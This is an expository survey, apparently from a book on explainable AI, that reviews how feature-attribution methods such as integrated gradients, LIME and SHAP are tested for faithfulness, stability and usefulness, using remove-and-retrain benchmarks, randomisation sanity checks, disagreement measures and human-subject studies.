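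Sundararajan and colleagues avoided deletion experiments on the grounds that the score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike the training data. This effect can be large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

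They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 uninformative features and began removing the informative ones.

### Removing features and retraining

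Hooker and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It has three steps:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

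The table gives accuracy, averaged over five networks, after 90% of the pixels were removed. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap (bird species) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
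| Integrated gradients, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 29.4% | 14.9% | 27.8% |

Integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, while removing a random 90% lowered it by 29.

Part of the reason may be how the benchmark treats negative attributions. A pixel that counts strongly against the predicted class has a large negative attribution, so it ranks last. Removing 90% of the pixels therefore leaves the most negative ones in place, and a new network can learn from them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, so that only their size mattered, integrated gradients slightly beat the random ranking. They concluded that size may be much more informative than sign. The baseline may also have contributed, since they computed integrated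 gradients from a black image but replaced removed pixels with the average colour.

Integrated gradients also did badly on the small CIFAR-10 images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found similarly poor results and noted that the method still satisfies axioms such as completeness. The method can satisfy these axioms and still do badly because they govern how it divides one model's output among the pixels, not whether another model needs the top-ranked pixels.

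### A retrained model is a different model

The new network has the same architecture as the original, but it may rely on other features. Suppose the original identifies a bird species by the beak, though the tail would work equally well. A perfectly faithful attribution highlights the beak. A new network trained on images without beaks learns to use the tail instead, and its accuracy matches the original's, so the attribution looks worthless.

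Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that a fall in accuracy is still informative, because it means the removed pixels were very likely useful to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. Removing larger and larger shares of the pixels should help to distinguish these cases, since accuracy will drop once every copy of the information is gone.

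However, even a fall in accuracy can be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither method uses any information about the network, but a rectangle can hide a whole bird, while the bird is still visible between scattered pixels.

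The benchmark therefore rewards maps whose top-ranked pixels lie close together. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps slightly before ranking the pixels, which improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons on this benchmark and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better result even after losing all its information about the model. For example, if the label depends only on the first of two pixels, a map that always ranks that pixel first does best, whichever pixel the model uses.

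The blurring experiment is weaker evidence than the rectangles, which contain none of the information in a map. Blurring may average out noise and make that information easier to use, in which case the improvement is legitimate.

This bias toward compact regions may partly explain why the squared and averaged maps did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects. It does not easily explain why integrated gradients did worse than randomly chosen pixels, which are highly scattered.

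### How the replacement can decide the winner

Each of these tests must replace the features it removes with something, and so must LIME and integrated gradients. A method has an advantage when the test uses the same replacement as the method.

Suppose a detector for a black-and-white bird computes its score by subtracting the brightness of the head patch from the brightness of the wing patch, so it uses both patches equally. In one photograph the wing is white (1) and the head is black (0), so the score is 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the wing 1 and the head 0, because the head already matches the baseline. A white baseline reverses these values. LIME also ranks the wing first if it fills switched-off patches with black, and the head first if it fills them with white.

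| Ranking | Deletion area, filling with black | Deletion area, filling with white |
|---|---|---|
| Wing first (black baseline) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Head first (white baseline) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each ranking scores better on the test that replaces removed features with the baseline used to compute that ranking. Someone who ran only the test with black replacements would conclude that the black baseline gives more faithful explanations, although nothing about the model is a reason to prefer either baseline.

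Real comparisons often have this problem. For example, blurred baselines for integrated gradients did especially well in a test that deleted pixels by blurring them. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a method called RISE alongside their tests. It darkens random parts of an image and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel stays visible. Their deletion test also sets pixels to zero. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and LIME had 0.122.

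The shared replacement cannot fully explain RISE's advantage over LIME, because RISE also scored higher, 0.727 to 0.694, on the insertion test, which starts from a blurred image. RISE also ran the model 8,000 times per image, whereas LIME ran it 1,000 times. However, in *Why do These Match?* (2019), a study of networks that judge how similar two images are, LIME beat RISE at deletion on a set of animal photographs.

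No replacement for missing pixels is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region restored to a plain background may look like a balloon. They did not use blurring in the deletion test because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained.

### Comparing an explanation with random ones

Random selections offer a partial remedy that needs no retraining. If removing any five words makes a text strange, then five random words should do about as much general damage as the five that an explanation selects. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, published in March, build a statistical test on this idea. They keep the top 20% of the words, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

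share kept = (score with selected words − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

In one example, a model gives a film review a score of 0.78, the selected words alone score 0.72, and an empty text scores 0.50. The selected words therefore keep 0.22 of the 0.28 difference between the full review and the empty text, or 79%. The calculation is then repeated for 50 random selections of equal size. If the explanation keeps a larger share than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

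A random selection would reach a win rate of at least 92% on a single text roughly one time in ten, since the p-value under their formula is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10. Averages over hundreds of texts are more reliable evidence.

One study tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention weights and plain gradients as the explanations. In the deletion tests, the explanation beat random selection less than half the time for 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. For a few reviews, the gradient ranked the word "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous" and did worse than every random selection.

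The results here also depended on the replacement. Basu and Chakraborty tried filling the gaps with passages from other texts instead of just deleting words. For Llama 3.2, this lowered the win rate of attention from 86% to 43% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On long film reviews, the win rate rose from 71% to 92%. Comparing with random selections therefore does not completely cancel the effects of strange inputs. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both replacements and trusting a result more when the two agree, as they did for Qwen 2.5 on the sentence task, at about 77% each.

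Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on large models because it needed too much memory, but they tested both it and LIME on BERT. LIME beat random selection by a statistically significant margin on 11.4% of short film reviews and on none of the texts in four other datasets. Integrated gradients did so on no texts in any of the five datasets, although Basu and Chakraborty describe its results on BERT as strong.

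The 0% rates may exaggerate the failure. With 100 random selections for BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the p-values were corrected for multiple testing across all 500 texts in a dataset, no text could count as significant unless at least 50 did. The rate could then be 0% even if the explanations beat every random selection on dozens of texts.

### An audit that needed a random comparison

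Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, published in August, had no random comparison, which makes one of their main results hard to interpret. They trained models to predict levels of chronic malnutrition in regions of Madagascar from 83 features, such as rainfall and rice production. For each prediction f(x), they replaced the top k features with their averages and calculated

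fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

Ralinirina and colleagues found that for an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, the fidelity of both LIME and SHAP was about 0.62 whether they removed 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features. They conclude that the model was overconfident, so its predictions shifted by a similar amount whichever features they removed, and fidelity no longer distinguished good explanations from bad ones.

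A very good explanation could also produce these numbers. If the model relied on only three features and both methods found them, removing 79 more would have no further effect. Replacing three random features would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. Fidelity would again be about 0.62 if the choice of features made no difference, but usually close to 1 if the model relied on only three.

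The audit also seems to interpret its fidelity measure backwards. Under the formula, a fidelity of 1 means that the prediction did not change, so low values are better when top features are removed, but the paper treats high values as a sign of faithfulness. For a neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by less than 2% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's top three. The paper takes the resulting LIME fidelity of 0.984 as evidence that those features were important. Its overall "Trust Score" averages fidelity with a measure of stability, so explanations score higher when they choose features that make little difference.

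### Features inside a language model

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested whether attributions predict the effect of changing such features in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

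In one experiment, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using features inside GPT-2. They computed attributions for the probes and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

| Probe | Correlation of integrated gradients with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
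|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Integrated gradients weakly predicted the size of the effects and did not predict their direction. SHAP did about the same. On the neural-network probe, the attribution methods agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, which is further evidence that methods can agree without being faithful.

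However, the attributions explained the probes, not GPT-2, where the effects occurred. Integrated gradients is exactly right for the linear probe, so any error must come from the difference between the probe and GPT-2, or from the averaging.

Averaging the attributions could by itself explain the result on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in the baseline sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both sets at random from the same collection, so this difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly arbitrary. The probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. Attributions for single sentences, which avoid the problem, had a correlation of about 0.14 with the direction in which switching features off changed the output. The near-zero figures are therefore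 weaker evidence than they appear that integrated gradients predicts direction poorly.

In another test, researchers edited sentences and checked whether the attributions could identify the features that had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, integrated gradients ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they deleted the one word that carried the opinion, it did so 51% of the time. They suspect that a deletion makes small changes to many features.

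### Training the model for the test

Remove-and-retrain uses a model that has learned to handle altered inputs but isn't the one that the attributions explain. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method described by Basu and Chakraborty, fine-tunes the original model on altered inputs, which still changes the model, but less than retraining does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the model on altered inputs from the start, before anyone computes an explanation.

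Their August paper defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of changes, such as removing any one word, and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: for every change in the set, the effect that the attribution predicts is within ξ of the effect on the model's output.
- Validity: the model's training covered changes of this kind.

In the cake example, if the set contains only removals of single ingredients, the attribution (1, 1) meets the first condition exactly, but (1, 0) from integrated gradients does not. If the set also includes removing both ingredients, no attribution meets the first condition exactly. Even a perfect attribution would fail the second condition if the model's training data had no examples with missing ingredients.

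Madsen and colleagues argue that standard training guarantees neither condition. Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes to the input, and methods that remove words usually replace them with something the model has not learned to treat as missing. These methods may still work on a given model, but users have no guarantee that they will.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore text in which a mask token hides a random share of the words, from none to all, so it has learned to treat a mask as a missing word. A word's attribution is how much the output's score falls when a mask replaces that word. The first condition therefore holds automatically for single words, but it may not hold for groups of words, because words interact as the egg and the flour do.

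This avoids the main objection to remove-and-retrain, since the model under test is the one people use. But it requires control over training, so it cannot help someone explain a model trained in the usual way. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They work for Guide Labs, a company that builds models like Steerling-8B.

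Results from familiar masks can also be hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to restore hidden words may guess the missing one from its neighbours. If someone masks "York" in "New York City", the output may hardly change, even if the model uses the word when it is visible. The attribution then measures what the word adds to the rest of the text, which can be much less than the model's reliance on it.

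## Experiments on whether explanations change only when they should

Researchers can also test an explanation method by computing an explanation twice and comparing the results. The explanation should change if the model has changed and stay the same if nothing relevant has. These tests don't require a known correct explanation or replacement values for missing features, so they work on ordinary models.

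### Replacing the weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the attributions at each stage. If a map barely changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone debug the network. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

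The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. A bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of Inception-v3 had been randomised. Two measures of image structure and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the attributions also stayed high. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. With the signs included, however, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

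The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula explains both results. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black, the baseline is black, and two linear models have unrelated random weights. Integrated gradients gives zero to the same 80% of pixels for both models, so the rank correlation of the absolute values is at least 0.98. The rank correlation of the signed values is about 0, because the signs on the digit are random. The zeros are correct relative to a black baseline, but a map of the absolute values shows more about the picture than about the model.

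Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who helped develop integrated gradients, replied to an early version of these tests in *A Note about* (2018). They printed under each map the sum of its attributions, which approximates the difference between the raw scores for the digit and for a black image. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the same range, which removes this information. They acknowledged the loss but argued that it would not affect how people see the maps.

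Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. On Inception, leaving it out roughly halved the structural similarity between the original and randomised maps. On BERT, the typical similarity fell to about zero with or without it. They suggest this is because a word's attribution is summed over its embedding, so positive and negative values cancel. They checked only about ten examples of each kind, and integrated gradients loses completeness without the factor. Still, comparing the two versions is an easy way to see how much of a map comes from the input.

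### Disputes over the randomisation test

Recent papers confirm that the choice of similarity measure can decide the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network. For one attribution method, the new maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a structural similarity of only about 0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a method whose maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, although their highest-scoring tenths overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give. Integrated gradients maps changed most in that comparison, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. In *GeoXplain* (2026), the integrated gradients map for a weather model became almost uniform once the whole model was randomised.

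LIME also passes, but its result is rather uninformative. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on which superpixels were present, so LIME gave every superpixel the same value. The paper counted this as zero similarity.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the result also depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. The correct maps for the random and trained networks would then look alike, and their similarity would not be evidence of a flaw in the method.

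They therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, one from each of two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the object from the first group determined the label. Maps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation passed this test as easily as the plain gradient did.

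Yona and Greenfeld present example maps instead of similarity scores and did not test integrated gradients, but their objection still weakens the case against methods that fail on simple pictures. They agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they think this requirement may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

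### Running LIME more than once

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions every time if the baseline is fixed. LIME draws new altered copies of the input on each run, so its explanation can change even when the model, input and settings stay the same. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's explanations vary when it is rerun on the same input. They trained a random forest to classify breast tumours from 30 features and ran LIME 100 times on one patient, asking for the top five features. Only three features appeared every time. They also tested a network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. The table gives averages over all pairs of 20 runs. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the two runs' feature lists.

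| Prediction | Same top feature, LIME | Same top feature, S-LIME | Overlap of top five, LIME | Overlap of top five, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour | 61% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first patient | 37% | 100% | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, second patient | 31% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.78 |

An overlap of 0.18 means that two runs typically shared only one or two of their five features. A doctor who ran LIME only once would not see this variation. These runs used 1,000 altered copies, a fifth of the current default for tables, so explanations made with the default should be more stable.

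S-LIME, their remedy, increases the number of copies until the choice of features is reliable. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two best candidates and estimates the probability p that a fresh sample would reverse their order. If p is above a chosen limit α, it starts again with more copies:

new number = old number × (Z_α / Z_p)²

Here Z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the number of copies rises from 1,000 to about 3,800. If two features matter equally, no number of copies will determine their order, so the user has to set a maximum. Zhou, Hooker and Wang set it at 10,000 for the tumour data and 100,000 for the sepsis data.

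Other remedies have drawbacks:

- *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed. This makes the explanation repeatable, but another seed might give a different one.
- One variant of LIME replaces the random copies with real training rows near the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that it may approximate the model badly where there are few such rows.
- Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, measure the instability instead of removing it. They run LIME repeatedly and report how often the runs select the same features and whether the coefficients agree within their margins of error. If two runs select five features each and share four, the first index is 80%.

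Repeated runs and larger samples both require more queries to the model, and *BayLIME* (2020) points out that limiting queries to save time makes the inconsistency worse.

More copies also can't remove disagreements caused by the settings. Changing the kernel width can reverse a coefficient's sign however large the sample is. Tan and colleagues found that when the replacement value changed, the overlap between lists of top features stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 copies.

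### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested whether maps stay the same when a photograph changes too little for a person to notice. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and raised or lowered each pixel at random by 8 units on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted classes did not change, but for integrated gradients and two other methods, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

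That is still far above the 2% or so expected by chance for an image of 50,000 pixels, and the overall shape of the maps changed little. Changes designed to disrupt the map had a much larger effect. In one example, they moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

A changed map may still be correct. In the cake example, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when flour becomes scarcer than egg. The number of cakes hardly changes, but both gradients are right. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that the gradient correctly measures a network's sensitivity at each input, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is erratic. A method that gave both inputs the same map would be more stable but less faithful.

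They trace the problem to curvature and the large number of pixels. A small change δ to the input changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a model S = g(w·x), where g is a curve, the relative change in each pixel's gradient is

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels. This simple model explains why tiny changes can add up, but not why rankings change, because every pixel's gradient changes by the same proportion. Rankings change only in more complicated networks, where the gradients of different pixels can change by different proportions.

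### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the inputs in a way that should not affect explanations. One network classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate. The two networks otherwise had the same weights, and they gave the same prediction for every image.

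Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks. For example, if a linear model gives a pixel a weight of 1 and the pixel's value is 0.8, its attribution is 0.8. After the shift, its value and attribution are both −0.2. A black baseline, set to the lowest pixel value in each case, gives 0.8 both times.

The zero baseline failed because zero represented black for the first network and white for the second, so the two maps were computed relative to different colors. A black baseline also failed when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would have prevented this, because the formula depends only on the difference between input and baseline and on the gradients between them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that users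 can choose the wrong baseline without noticing than that the calculation is unreliable.

### Counting only unchanged predictions

For the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images and compared the attribution maps before and after for four networks. They discarded cases where the alteration changed the predicted class, because the explanation should then change too. The table gives their averages for ImageNet, with rank correlations converted back to the usual scale, where 0 means unrelated.

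| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets and LIME the least. Grad-CAM starts from a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, so small changes have less effect on its maps.

Several features of the benchmark make the scores hard to interpret. It compares maps pixel by pixel after rotating or shifting the image, so a map that correctly follows a moving object counts as unstable. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value. A superpixel covers about 1,500 of the values in a map, so LIME's "top 100" is an arbitrary selection from a tie. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much LIME's maps vary between runs on an unaltered image.

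The reported share of predictions that stayed the same is also inconsistent. The average for ImageNet is given as 63%, but even the highest rates reported for the five alterations, on any network and dataset, would average at most 41%. Discarding changed predictions is still sensible, but it does not guarantee that the model's reasons stayed the same. As Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge, the top class can remain the same even when confidence falls sharply.

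### Equally accurate models

Equally accurate models that rely on different features should have different explanations, because the proof about correlated features shows that no single strict ranking can be faithful to them all. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tested whether differences between explanations match differences in the models' behaviour. Metamorphic testing tests software by checking expected relationships between outputs when the correct output is unknown.

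The June paper trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality. It kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine models whose error was within 15% of the best. It then changed one feature at a time and compared the effects with the attributions from LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The table shows how often each expectation failed.

| Expectation | Houses, LIME | Houses, SHAP | Wine, LIME | Wine, SHAP |
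|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature has a larger effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Low-ranked features have almost no effect | 30% | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| The top two effects are in the same ratio as the attributions | 33% | 51% | 69% | 70% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 2% | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 72% | 76% | too few cases | 66% |

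Random attributions would fail the first expectation about half the time, so the attributions from both methods contained real information about the models. Their sizes were much less reliable than their order. However, these tests measure sensitivity, while SHAP measures contributions. Sensitivity and contributions rank the investments in the earlier example in opposite orders, so correct contributions would fail the first expectation there.

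When two models had different top features, the differences rarely matched the models' behaviour. The last expectation requires two conditions to hold, so if each held by chance half the time, the expectation would fail 75% of the time, which is close to the observed rates.

LIME almost always ranked the same feature first. Its top feature differed between two models in 3% of comparisons on the house-price data and under 1% on the wine data, compared with 10% and 12% for SHAP. Either one feature dominated or LIME failed to show differences between the models, and Spieker and colleagues do not determine which. All 16 house-price models belonged to the same family, so they may have been similar. The study also used only 50 test inputs per dataset and did not include deep networks.

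### Different methods on the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), a study of conflicts between explanation methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought that attribution scores were not comparable between methods.

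Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks the features of a loan application as income (+), debt (−), age (+), savings (+), and another ranks them as income (−), age (+), savings (+), debt (−). The first four measures below use only the top three features.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features on both lists | 2/3 |
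| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 4/6 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, on models for tables, text and images. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels. Agreement therefore seems to depend on the size of the features, though the two image comparisons also used different methods.

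Two explanations can share top features by chance. One dataset described criminal defendants with seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, and random lists share 71% on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 on this dataset would be no better than chance.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the cake, the gradient, removal and the Shapley value all give different numbers because each measures something different. In *qZACH-ViT*, the gradient and occlusion methods highlighted a narrow region of a medical scan, while Grad-CAM and the model's built-in map were more diffuse. Someone who sees only the maps can't tell whether the methods measure different things or one of them has failed.

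Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between explanations, using pairs selected for strong disagreement. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the options, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the model, and choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and about a third had no clear way to resolve them.

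### Consistent but wrong

A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable across runs and small input changes, but it would fail the randomisation test. An edge detector would fail too, although its output depends on the image. A method could pass the test by using the network's weights to generate an arbitrary pattern. The pattern would change whenever the weights did and otherwise stay the same, but it would contain no information about which features mattered. Dylan Slack and others showed in 2020, in work that Zhou, Hooker and Wang cite, that a model's owner can also deliberately make LIME's explanations misleading.

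Consistency is therefore not sufficient for faithfulness, and some kinds of consistency are not even necessary. Faithful explanations of an erratic model must change sharply between similar inputs, and different questions about a model can have different correct answers. But repeated runs should agree when the model, input, settings and question are all fixed, because there is only one correct answer. If two runs of LIME then rank different features first, at least one of them is wrong.

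## Studies of people using the explanations

A faithful, stable explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. To measure usefulness, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without explanations. Common tasks are predicting a model's output, judging whether a prediction is correct, choosing the better of two models, and making a decision, such as a diagnosis, with a model's help.

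None of these tasks measures faithfulness. People may misread or ignore a faithful attribution, and an unfaithful one can improve their decisions, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example showed. Predicting the model's output comes closest, because the right answer depends only on what the model does, while a diagnosis also depends on the doctor's skill and the model's accuracy.

### The experiments in the LIME paper

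Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. In the first, crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning compared explanations from the original newsgroup classifier with explanations from the cleaned version. Each worker saw explanations for six posts, with six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier that would do better in the real world. The right answer was the cleaned version, which did better on the web pages.

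"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested 100 workers in each of four conditions. Each condition paired LIME or the greedy word-deletion method with submodular pick or randomly chosen posts. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four. LIME beat the greedy method, and submodular pick greatly improved on random choice. Since the greedy explanations also worked, workers may not have needed accurate coefficients. Seeing a word like "Posting" on the list could have been enough to identify the worse classifier.

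In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Each worker saw ten explanations of ten words each. Ten workers took part in the first round, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of those, and five more cleaned each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 final classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each path from the original classifier to a final one took about 11 minutes of work. With submodular pick, workers removed an average of 200 words per path, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

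The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This is good evidence that the deletions were sensible, because accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations. But the experiment had no group that deleted words without seeing explanations, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to LIME.

In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, and the mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked,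 then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs again. The flaw was also easy to see, since 12 students had suspected it before they saw any explanation. Because every student judged a bad classifier, the experiment could not show whether LIME would also lower their trust in a good one.

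### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

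Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input and the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

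LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, with a margin of 9.6. None of the other four methods had a clear effect on either kind of data.

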